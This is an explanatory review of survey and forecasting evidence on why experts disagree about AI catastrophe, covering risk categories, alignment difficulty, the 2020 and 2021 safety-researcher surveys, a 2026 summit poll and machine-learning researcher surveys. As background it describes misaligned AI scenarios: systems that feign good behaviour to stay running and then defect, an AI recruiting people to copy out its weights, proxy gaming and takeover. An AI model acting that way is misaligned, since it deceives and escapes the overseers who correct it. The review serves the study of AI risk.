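# Survey and tournament evidence on why people disagree about AI risk

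## How disagreement about AI risk is measured

In surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI risk, researchers and forecasters estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of a large part of humanity, extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Their estimates vary widely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a 2023 study in which one group of 11 participants started with a median estimate of 25% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while another group of 11 started with a median of 0.1%.

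People also disagree about what would cause a catastrophe. Someone who fears a bioweapon designed with AI help and someone who fears an AI system that escapes its developers may give the same probability of catastrophe but want quite different responses.

### The sources of risk

A *risk source* is a kind of cause through which AI might bring about a catastrophe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), distinguishes four, mostly by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who might, for instance, have an AI system help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, a system that runs a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.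 Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or repairing one system would not have prevented the harm.

Other writers categorize AI risks differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, divide them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They count both loss of control and ordinary unreliability as malfunctions, so that category covers much of what Shah and colleagues split into misalignment and mistakes. The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) treats the concentration of power in a few hands and a geopolitical shift toward authoritarian states as separate categories. It also has a catch-all category, the "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up and no single event is to blame.

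Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a malicious human to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between the two. He argues that once AI systems act as agents, misusing one will mostly consist of telling it to do something on its own, and from then on the two cases will look much alike. This overlap complicates surveys because two respondents can imagine the same disaster but choose different categories, and so appear to disagree.

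### Levels and rankings

The *risk level* is the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. The *risk ranking* is the order in which that person ranks the possible sources of such a catastrophe. People can agree on either one while disagreeing on the other. For example, someone who gives a probability of 40% and someone who gives 0.4% can both rank misalignment first.

People who publish opinions on AI risk often rank the possible failures without estimating how likely they are. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* includes a guess that the hot mess is the most likely form of failure if the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work) goes badly, but no estimate of how likely that is. Shah and colleagues likewise judge severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment,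 without giving probabilities.

Researchers can separate how respondents rank the possible causes of a catastrophe from how likely they think it is by asking them to suppose it has already happened and divide 100% among the causes. A group's median shares may not add up to 100%, although its mean shares do.

### Reading the numbers

The forecasting studies define a *catastrophe* as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. An *existential catastrophe* is much worse, and its definition varies. Rosenberg and colleagues define it as extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. A respondent who expects AI to kill a billion people but expects the survivors to rebuild should give a high probability to a catastrophe and a very low one to an existential catastrophe.

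Answers to such questions are badly skewed, so the choice of average matters. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%, the median (the middle answer) is 2%, while the mean is 13.6%, most of which comes from one person. If that person moves to 90%, the mean rises to 19.6% and the median stays the same. The mean therefore reflects the alarmed minority, which the median hides, but it is a poor guide to the middle respondent's view. The size of a change also depends on how it is measured. A move from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, but it is a tenfold increase in the estimated probability.

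A *conditional forecast* is the probability someone gives to an event, assuming that another event happens. Researchers use conditional forecasts to look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a participant who puts existential catastrophe at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. The participant's estimate falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it does not. Weighted by their chances, these two estimates must average to 25%, so a coherent forecaster who would lower their estimate after one answer must raise it after the other. Researchers use such figures to calculate how much a person expects their estimate to change and how much the gap between two people's estimates would change.

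Several studies compare AI specialists with *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, says government-funded forecasting tournaments showed that ordinary people could match or perhaps beat experts in some domains (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). It is unknown whether this skill carries over to rare events decades away. Karger concedes that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the resulting figures could be too high or too low.

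Nobody can yet check forecasts of AI risk by 2100, and even the eventual outcome may not settle who was more accurate. If an AI catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If the century passes safely, a person who put the risk at 0.1% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.9%, and a person who put it at 20% will have given it 80%. The evidence would then favour the first person by a factor of only about 1.25, because both thought a safe century was likely.

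*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that probabilities are a poor format for expressing views on AI risk because the uncertainty is mostly ignorance, with little of the randomness that probabilities describe well. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one face and might have one on three others. Someone asked how confident they should be that a star will come up could reasonably answer one in six. Someone asked whether a star could come up could reasonably answer four in six. Two people with identical knowledge can therefore report very different numbers because they interpret the question differently. This may explain some of the spread in AI risk surveys, but the probabilities alone don't show how much.

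### The alignment-difficulty explanation

*Alignment difficulty* is how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals. Disagreement about it is an obvious possible reason why people rank sources of AI risk differently. The *alignment-difficulty explanation* is the claim that it is the main reason.

The essay *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* gives the reasoning behind it most plainly. If transformative AI arrives, the danger that people will misuse an aligned system does not depend on how hard it was to align. Misuse therefore makes up a larger share of the risk when alignment is easier, and the essay also recommends moving resources toward structural and geopolitical problems in the easy cases. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published by the AI developer Anthropic, makes much the same argument. In its optimistic scenarios, where existing techniques are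 largely sufficient for alignment, the main risks are intentional misuse and the harms that widespread automation and shifts in international power might bring.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an operator who wants to set up a dictatorship with AGI needs the AGI to act on the operator's goals. Catastrophic misuse therefore seems to require a sufficiently aligned system, which would mean that success at alignment reduces the risk of misalignment but raises the risk of misuse. They say this tradeoff depends on context and needs empirical study, and they reject the idea that it can be proved from the concepts alone.

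An invented example makes the logic exact. Let the probability of advanced AI be 0.9 for everyone, and let everyone agree that an aligned system has a 0.05 chance of leading to catastrophe through misuse. Then:

Misalignment risk = 0.9 × P(alignment fails) × P(catastrophe if it fails)

Misuse risk = 0.9 × P(alignment succeeds) × 0.05

| Invented person | P(alignment fails) | P(catastrophe if it fails) | Misalignment risk | Misuse risk |
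|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 18% | 2.7% |
| B | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.7% | 2.7% |

A and B fit the explanation because they disagree only about whether alignment will fail, and that difference reverses their rankings. C does not fit it, because C agrees with A that alignment has a 40% chance of failing, yet ranks misuse first, as B does. B ranks misuse first because B thinks alignment will almost certainly work, while C does so because C thinks the world would almost certainly survive if alignment failed. A study that collects only rankings cannot distinguish B from C. Adding a question about alignment difficulty would still not explain why A and C differ, so the study also needs a question about whether the world would survive if alignment failed.

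The 0.9 chance that advanced AI arrives multiplies both risks, so disagreement about it changes the size of both risks but not which is larger. How much alignment difficulty matters depends on how likely someone thinks catastrophe is if alignment fails. If they put that probability at 0.5, misalignment becomes a larger risk than misuse once the chance of alignment failure passes about 9%, but if they put it at 0.02, the chance of failure has to pass about 71%.

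Some people may hold C's position. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take seriously the objection that a misaligned AGI might not seek extreme power, since moderate power could serve its goals about as well and disempowering humanity has drawbacks. They reject the objection because, for a sufficiently superior system, the benefits would be high and the drawbacks small, but a reader who accepts it will give an answer like C's. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* presents a partly similar view. In its account, the alignment problem remains unsolved, but current models fail in bounded ways. They misread an instruction or follow it too eagerly, and mostly do not covertly pursue a goal of their own, so one model can still monitor another. The essay does not treat this as a guarantee of safety, since bounded failures in high-stakes uses could also do extreme harm.

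The example simplifies by treating alignment as all or nothing and leaving out misuse of systems weaker than AGI. It also ignores the order of events, which is central to the essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*. The essay argues that humanity must first survive people deliberately using early AGI for harm, and that this earlier danger matters more than loss of alignment. Someone persuaded by it could rank misuse as the top risk while still thinking alignment is very hard.

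### Three kinds of evidence that a belief explains a disagreement

The easiest evidence to collect is a correlation. Researchers ask many people how hard alignment is and how likely each kind of catastrophe is, then check whether the answers are correlated. If they aren't, that is evidence against the idea that beliefs about alignment explain disagreement about risk, unless the question measured those beliefs badly or nearly everyone gave the same answer. If they are, the cause is still unclear. Someone already alarmed about AI may judge alignment hard for that reason, or a broader outlook may produce both answers. Karger raises this second possibility in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Participants' estimates of different risks were correlated in a 2022 tournament, perhaps because people disagree about how fragile the world is or how well regulators respond, neither of which is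 specific to AI.

Researchers can also hold the belief fixed and see whether the gap shrinks, either by comparing people who share the belief or by having everyone forecast on the same assumption. If A assigned the same probability to alignment failure as B, the 17-percentage-point gap between their estimates of misalignment risk would disappear. A and C already share that belief but still differ by 17 points, so it cannot explain their gap. In a real example, Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups gave median probabilities of 90% and 88% that powerful AI would exist by 2100. That two-point difference cannot account for the large gap between their risk estimates.

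This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone because it shows how much people still disagree about risk when they share an assumption. It does not establish a cause, because people who agree about alignment may also agree about many other things that nobody measured. A crude question can also leave disagreement that a better question would have explained. And people may accept the same assumption but interpret it differently. Karger acknowledges that the two groups may have imagined different levels of ability when they agreed about powerful AI.

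The remaining method is to ask people what would change their minds. If A's estimate would drop from 18% to 1% on learning that alignment is easy, then it depends heavily on the belief that alignment is hard, at least as A sees it. This method examines individual reasoning more directly than any comparison across a group. But the answers are people's predictions about themselves, and people's accounts of how their beliefs changed are unclear even afterwards. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had worked through a joint study with an opponent. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers could only class as complicated.

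People can expect the answer to a question to change their risk estimate a lot, even when the question isn't about the belief behind that estimate. In the 2023 study, one highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their estimates by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence than as something that itself makes AI more dangerous.

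A proper test of the alignment-difficulty explanation would use all of these methods on the same people and record their rankings as well as their levels. Each existing study covers part of this. The studies are two 2021 surveys of safety researchers, a very large survey of people who have published in machine learning (the field that builds systems by training them on data), the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, a survey of AI experts about the arguments behind their views, and a standing panel of experts.

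| Year | Who answered | How many | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | 44 | Levels |
| 2021 | AI safety and governance researchers | 75 | Rankings, given an existential catastrophe |
| 2022 | Superforecasters and domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 | Levels, with written arguments and short-run forecasts |
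| 2023 | Skeptical and concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues | 22 | Levels and the beliefs behind them; sources in part |
| 2023 | Authors at leading machine-learning venues | 2,778 | Levels; concern about particular scenarios; some views on alignment |
| 2025 | AI experts | 111 | Beliefs and reactions to safety arguments |
| 2025–2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Varies by round | Levels, under assumed speeds of AI progress |

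## Surveys of AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers also disagree about AI risk, although they share a profession and read much of the same material. Surveys of them were conducted in August 2020 and May 2021, when the field was still small, and in February 2026. Each had between 44 and 75 respondents, and there are no published results from any of them on how hard respondents think alignment is. The surveys still show how far rankings differ among people who all take AI risk seriously, and they contain a few hints about why.

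### The 2020 survey of scenarios

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online questionnaire to 135 people working on AI safety or AI governance, and 75 replied. Most recipients worked at research organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) explains that it had become unclear which accounts of an AI catastrophe experts believed. Critics had attacked the original accounts by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the newer alternatives mostly existed as blog posts.

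The organisers told respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred. Respondents then gave a probability to each of five scenarios and to a catch-all "other" option.

Three of the scenarios are forms of misalignment. In "Superintelligence", named after Bostrom's 2014 book, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. Two more come from *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the influence-seeking scenario, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and these later fail catastrophically. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the blogger Scott Alexander's essay on the survey, explains that a system with almost any goal has reason to behave well as long as doing so keeps it running and in charge of resources, so it can look just like a system that shares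 its developers' goals. When something unusual weakens human control, many such systems may stop behaving well at once.

In the easy-to-measure scenario, AI systems pursue what is easy to express as a number instead of what people care about. Alexander gives the example of a police robot that is told to reduce the crime rate and responds by making crimes harder to report. As such systems take over more of society, humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.

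The other two scenarios involve deliberate human action. "War" is a war between humans that would not have ended in catastrophe without developments in AI. "Misuse" is any other intentional use of AI that causes an existential catastrophe, for instance by terrorists with a new bioweapon or a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power permanently.

The scenario question asked respondents to assume that an AI existential catastrophe had happened, so the answers show how they ranked the scenarios, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The same respondents also estimated that likelihood, and Alexander reports answers from 0.1% to 100%. Two people at these extremes could have given identical answers to the scenario question.

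The format also hides some of the reasoning behind a ranking. If misalignment and misuse were the only options, A, B and C, the three invented people in the previous section, would give misalignment 87%, 17% and 21% of the total. B's and C's answers would look almost the same, although B expects alignment to succeed and C expects the world to survive if alignment fails.

### What the respondents answered

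As a group, the respondents considered the five scenarios about equally likely. Clarke and colleagues report median probabilities of 10% to 12.5% for the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were 15% to 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other".

Individual respondents were far more opinionated. Someone with no view would give each of the six options about 17%, but 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The middle half of the answers on "Superintelligence" ranged from 5% to 20%.

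Clarke and colleagues also give the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between a respondent's answer and the mean. It was 13 percentage points for "Superintelligence" and between 9 and 18 points across the six options. If the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, it would have been about 28 points for every option. The actual deviations were about a third to two thirds of that.

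Respondents had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die). Some of the disagreement may therefore be shallow, since people this unsure of an estimate might change it after an hour's conversation.

The near-tie between the scenarios depends partly on how the organisers divided them. When they added each respondent's figures for the three misalignment scenarios, the median total was 50%. Based on the means, misalignment gets 45% to 54%, while war and misuse get 15% to 18% each. As a group, then, these researchers put misalignment well ahead of the other risk sources. Part of their disagreement was about which kind of misalignment to expect, not whether misalignment is a bigger danger than misuse. The division may also have favoured misalignment, because respondents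 may give more probability to a source listed three times than to one listed once.

Researchers gave "Other" an average of 25%, but this category is harder to interpret. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, but most of these had no public write-up.

### Did any belief predict the rankings?

The organisers tried to find out which arguments had led people to work on AI risk. They sorted the arguments into "general" and "specific", but some respondents rejected or misunderstood the distinction, and the organisers drew no clear conclusions. They published only a shortened version of the results, which does not relate respondents' rankings to their risk estimates or cover alignment difficulty.

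Respondents' rankings were weakly related to their jobs. Alexander, who had seen more of the results, reports that people in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, while technical people gave more weight to AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. Reading from graphs, he estimates the difference at about 10% versus 15%. People may choose a job because of what they fear, or they may come to fear what they work on every day, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

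If beliefs about alignment difficulty dominated the rankings, people who gave a high probability to one misalignment scenario should usually have given high probabilities to the other two. When a reader asked whether the answers on different scenarios were correlated, Clarke replied that there were only weak correlations between some scenarios.

The weak correlations count slightly against the explanation, but they could have arisen even if it is true. If six probabilities have to add up to 100%, raising one forces others down. When all six vary equally, the average correlation between them is exactly −0.2, whatever people believe. The organisers had also asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, and Clarke said this could have weakened the correlations. And respondents might have agreed that misalignment was the main danger, because they thought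 alignment was hard, while disagreeing about whether one system or many would cause the disaster. The three misalignment figures would then be weakly correlated even though alignment difficulty determined their sum. Data on how that sum varied with respondents' beliefs about alignment would settle the matter, but the published results do not include them.

In the survey, 69% of respondents also said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn against concluding that respondents had come to doubt the scenario's premises, because they may instead have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first.

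The survey's wording limits what anyone can conclude from it. Several respondents complained that the scenarios overlapped. The organisers had struggled with this in about ten trial runs, in which a tester filled in the form while thinking aloud. They would change the design at one tester's suggestion, and the next would suggest changing it back. They also defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, including any existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI would have prevented. One reader pointed out that this covers a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have stopped if anyone had built one. A respondent who took the definition literally would assign a higher probability to "war" for reasons that have little to do with AI being dangerous.

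The organisers later concluded that many of their questions required more precision than the concepts allowed, so respondents could have interpreted the same question differently without anyone noticing. They recommended that similar surveys use more open questions, or interviews.

### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. The recipients were from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI.

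For both questions, respondents estimated how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The cause in the *research question* was that humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research, and in the *misalignment question* it was that AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Bensinger explained that the research question compared our world with one that made an enormous effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years before AGI arrived.

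| Question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Too little technical safety research | about 30% | 20% |
| AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | about 40% | 30% |

Dividing one row by the other gives about three quarters, but this is not the share of misalignment risk that comes from a lack of research, because the risk in one question is not a part of the risk in the other. One respondent answered 10% to the research question and 5% to the misalignment question, reasoning that a huge research effort might also prevent failures of coordination between people, such as a nuclear war. Another answered 20% to the research question and 90% to the misalignment question, and said that research is necessary but that humanity also needs a major effort on many other things.

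Bensinger found that many of these researchers thought misalignment was quite likely to ruin the future. The two answers don't show what share of AI risk they attributed to misalignment, because he did not ask about the total risk from AI, including risks from war and misuse.

The gap between a person's two answers is the closest measure of alignment difficulty in any of these surveys. Bensinger asked both questions partly because someone might expect misalignment to remain a serious danger even after a huge research effort, and would then give a lower answer to the research question. But a respondent who answered 26% and 66% gave three other reasons for a gap: developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, alignment might always make a system less capable so that competition favours unsafe ones, or alignment might be impossible. The gap therefore reflects beliefs about developers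 as well as beliefs about alignment, since a careless developer is a problem even if alignment is easy.

Bensinger plotted technical safety researchers separately from strategy researchers, who study governance and the likely course of AI development. He had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Berkeley center would assign a probability above 10% to a risk much like the one in the research question. Only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of these employers did so (58%). These were 10 of the 15 technical researchers and 1 of the other 4. The difference would fit with technical people worrying more about technical problems, but a group of four is too small to establish that they do.

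Answers differed more obviously by employer. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a mean answer of 80% to the misalignment question. The mean was about 21% among those who said they worked at OpenAI, and about 28% among all respondents who named an employer other than MIRI. Without the MIRI respondents, the mean for the whole survey would fall from about 40% to about 35%.

The two early surveys are also hard to reconcile. The 2020 respondents gave a median of 10% to an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, with a mean of 23%. Bensinger's respondents gave a median of 30% to one from misalignment alone, which should have been lower because it is only one of the ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. MIRI employees explain some of the gap, since they made up 19% of those who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, compared with 2% in 2020. But the respondents who named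 other employers still had a median of 26%.

The answer format may have contributed to the difference between the surveys. The 2020 survey listed probabilities to choose from, starting with the lowest, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger let respondents enter any number. He had also just argued publicly for a high estimate, in an exchange that some respondents had probably followed. His phrase "drastically less" was also vague. Bensinger would have counted losing 10% of the future's potential value as an existential catastrophe, while some readers thought the phrase meant losing most of it.

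Social pressure may have affected the answers too. One respondent to the 2020 survey later recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things he expected reputable colleagues to put at 10%. He gave his real estimate anyway, but others may have adjusted theirs.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. They record what researchers in a small field thought when the systems they worried about were mostly hypothetical, and the percentages don't show what safety researchers believe now.

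### Later studies that asked about scenarios

No later survey seems to have put the 2020 question to safety researchers in the same form. The closest successor is *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), for which McLean interviewed 17 safety experts about how human-level AI would play out and how things might go wrong. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But he met more opposition to such views than he had expected, and he concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think. Seventeen interviews cannot establish proportions, but his impression is compatible with the 2020 result, in which half the respondents gave misalignment 50% or less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also included safety researchers among its 111 respondents, but its main aim was to learn which beliefs and arguments lie behind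 people's estimates.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares risks using a much larger and broader group of 272 experts from research, industry, government and civil society. It is a *Delphi study*, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see the others' answers and reasons between rounds, and may revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

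Each expert rated only the risks within their expertise, out of 24 in total. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. This threshold is far lower than the death of 10% of humanity, and a cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses would meet it.

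The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity, and for misalignment. The "with mitigations" column gives the probability if governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

| Risk | Current practices continue | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
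| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The experts ranked false information, but not misalignment, among the top five risks by average severity, even though they thought misalignment more likely to be catastrophic. False information must rank higher because of harm below the catastrophic level. The ranking therefore depends on whether the question is about typical harm or the worst case, and people who seem to disagree about the biggest risk may just be answering different questions. The order within the table is also uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps with the one for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%).

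The categories also differ from the risk sources in the other studies in this report. Saeri and colleagues define dangerous capabilities as abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. If an expert gives this risk a high probability, that doesn't show which of the three sources they have in mind.

The researchers also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most. 26.8% of them chose weapons and cyberattacks, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts picked even the most common worry only about twice as often as chance.

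Saeri and colleagues found that experts judging the severity of AI risks disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. This disagreement was larger for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation than for risks such as cybercrime, where estimates can be based on past cases. It remained after the experts had seen one another's reasons over three rounds. They did not say how hard they thought alignment was, so the study cannot show whether differing views on that explain their disagreement about misalignment.

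### The 2026 Summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. Its organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, before the event, and published the answers of the 59 who consented. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote most of the survey report. The organisers say they checked all the report's claims by hand and found no errors.

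Attendees' median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%. Nine people answered 70% or more, and nobody answered less than 5%. The question did not mention AI, so these figures include other causes. One attendee said most of their probability came from downstream effects, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others disagreed about what disempowerment means, which explains some of the spread. One would not count a future in which AI systems are in charge but human preferences still have a major influence.

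The organisers also asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between the year and the risk estimate was only −0.25.

A straight-line relationship with timelines accounts for only about 6% of the variance in risk estimates, since the correlation is −0.25. With 59 respondents, that correlation is also uncertain. Its 95% interval, calculated with Fisher's transformation, runs from about −0.48 to 0.01, which just includes zero. Even if the correlation were −0.48, timelines would account for less than a quarter of the variance. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel offers a more direct test, because its members forecast risk under assumed speeds of AI progress.

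Attendees then said whether the people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward less.

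The scores don't show that the field has changed its mind about the main danger since the 2020 survey, in which misalignment had half the probability. People's preferences about extra resources also depend on how neglected a problem is. Suppose someone puts misaligned takeover at 20% and human takeover at 5%, and believes that 1,000 people work on misalignment and 50 on human takeover. They think misaligned takeover is four times as likely, but there are only 0.02 percentage points of risk per person working on it, compared with 0.1 for human takeover. They could sensibly want the next researcher to work on human takeover.

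Some attendees said they reasoned in this way. One considered all the listed problems extremely important and answered mainly by which seemed most neglected. Another wanted less of the community's effort to go to AI-enabled bioterrorism because they thought national security agencies would probably handle it. Clarke had made a related point when a reader tried to derive priorities from the 2020 survey's probabilities. He doubted this was reasonable, partly because the same work, such as improving cooperation, can reduce both misalignment and war.

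The Summit question was also ambiguous. A commenter suggested that some attendees had voted for more of everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget. Misalignment already has many people working on it, so under the fixed-budget reading it would score low even among people who consider it the greatest danger.

Still, the result could be related to alignment difficulty. In memos for the event, some attendees argued that alignment may be solvable and that developers have dealt with much of the worrying behaviour in current models. Others argued that current models are meaningfully misaligned and would be existentially dangerous if they were more capable. If the optimists were also the ones who wanted more work on human takeover, that would fit this explanation. The organisers did not ask about this in the survey, so their data cannot show whether the optimists held that view.

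### Who gets asked, and who answers

The published comments on the Summit survey were mostly about who had attended. One critic said that the organisers had chosen invitees partly for their agreement with a cluster of ideas around the effective altruism movement and two of its office hubs. He guessed that these ideas made up about 30% of the thinking on existential risk. Well-known proponents of them had written memos calling for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put these memos on the reading list. In his view, the organisers had then polled the attendees and presented their answers as the opinion of the field's leaders.

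The organiser who replied agreed that an event about existential risk selects for certain views. He also confirmed that some talks and popular memos had emphasised human takeover, and that some people had read the memos before taking the survey. But he thought many had probably answered before reading them, and he pointed out that the organisers soon began ordering the memos by attendees' votes. He thought the effect was real but smaller than the critic believed. Nobody can say how much of the +0.78 came from the memos, because there is no record of who had read what before answering.

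Another commenter named five groups outside the cluster, among them MIRI, academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. Who attended affects the rankings as well as the levels. If more people from MIRI, whose staff gave high estimates in 2021, had been there, attendees might well have wanted more work on misalignment.

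A more basic problem with all these surveys is that people rarely make a career of preventing a catastrophe they consider very unlikely. Those who think AI poses little existential risk mostly work on something else, as do many who worry mainly about AI's present harms, who often call themselves AI ethicists. Safety researchers' median risk estimate is therefore bound to be higher than that of AI experts in general. Rankings may have the same problem. Someone who thinks engineered pandemics are the main way AI could cause a catastrophe may work in biosecurity, and so be missed by a survey that recruits from AI safety organisations.

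Selection can also hide relationships between beliefs. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 is more likely to attend a summit on existential risk if they think AGI is extremely dangerous than if they think it is fairly safe. Attendees with long timelines will then have unusually high risk estimates, which makes the link between short timelines and high risk look weaker than it is among AI experts at large. The −0.25 from the Summit may therefore understate that link.

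Many of those invited also do not answer. In 2020, 60 of the 135 recipients did not reply, and in 2021 about 73 of 117 did not. If those 73 would have given an average of 10% on Bensinger's misalignment question, the true mean for the group he contacted would have been about 21%, roughly half of what he reported. Nobody knows whether the people who did not reply were less worried or just busier. Saeri and colleagues could track invitations to 826 experts, of whom 20% completed the survey. Other respondents had volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than experts in general.

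These biases matter most when someone treats a median from such a survey as the probability of an AI catastrophe. They matter less for the finding that safety researchers disagree about what would cause one, since a group chosen partly for its shared outlook should, if anything, disagree less than experts at large. To learn what people who don't work on AI safety believe, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group, researchers who have published machine-learning papers.

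## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Many people who publish machine-learning research give a substantial probability to an AI catastrophe, though most of them do not work on AI safety. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked such researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3% in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Among the 1,489 people who answered across three versions of the question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

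The answers also varied widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the 25th percentile as 1% and the 75th as 25%, so estimates from the most worried quarter of researchers were at least 25 times those from the least worried quarter.

### How the survey works

These figures come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026), which reports the fourth Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The organisers emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 in one of six leading venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

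The survey has run since 2016. For each edition, the table gives the year by which the combined forecast put the chance of *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) at 50%. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The last column gives the median probability of extinction or a similarly bad outcome.

| Edition | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Median risk |
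|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
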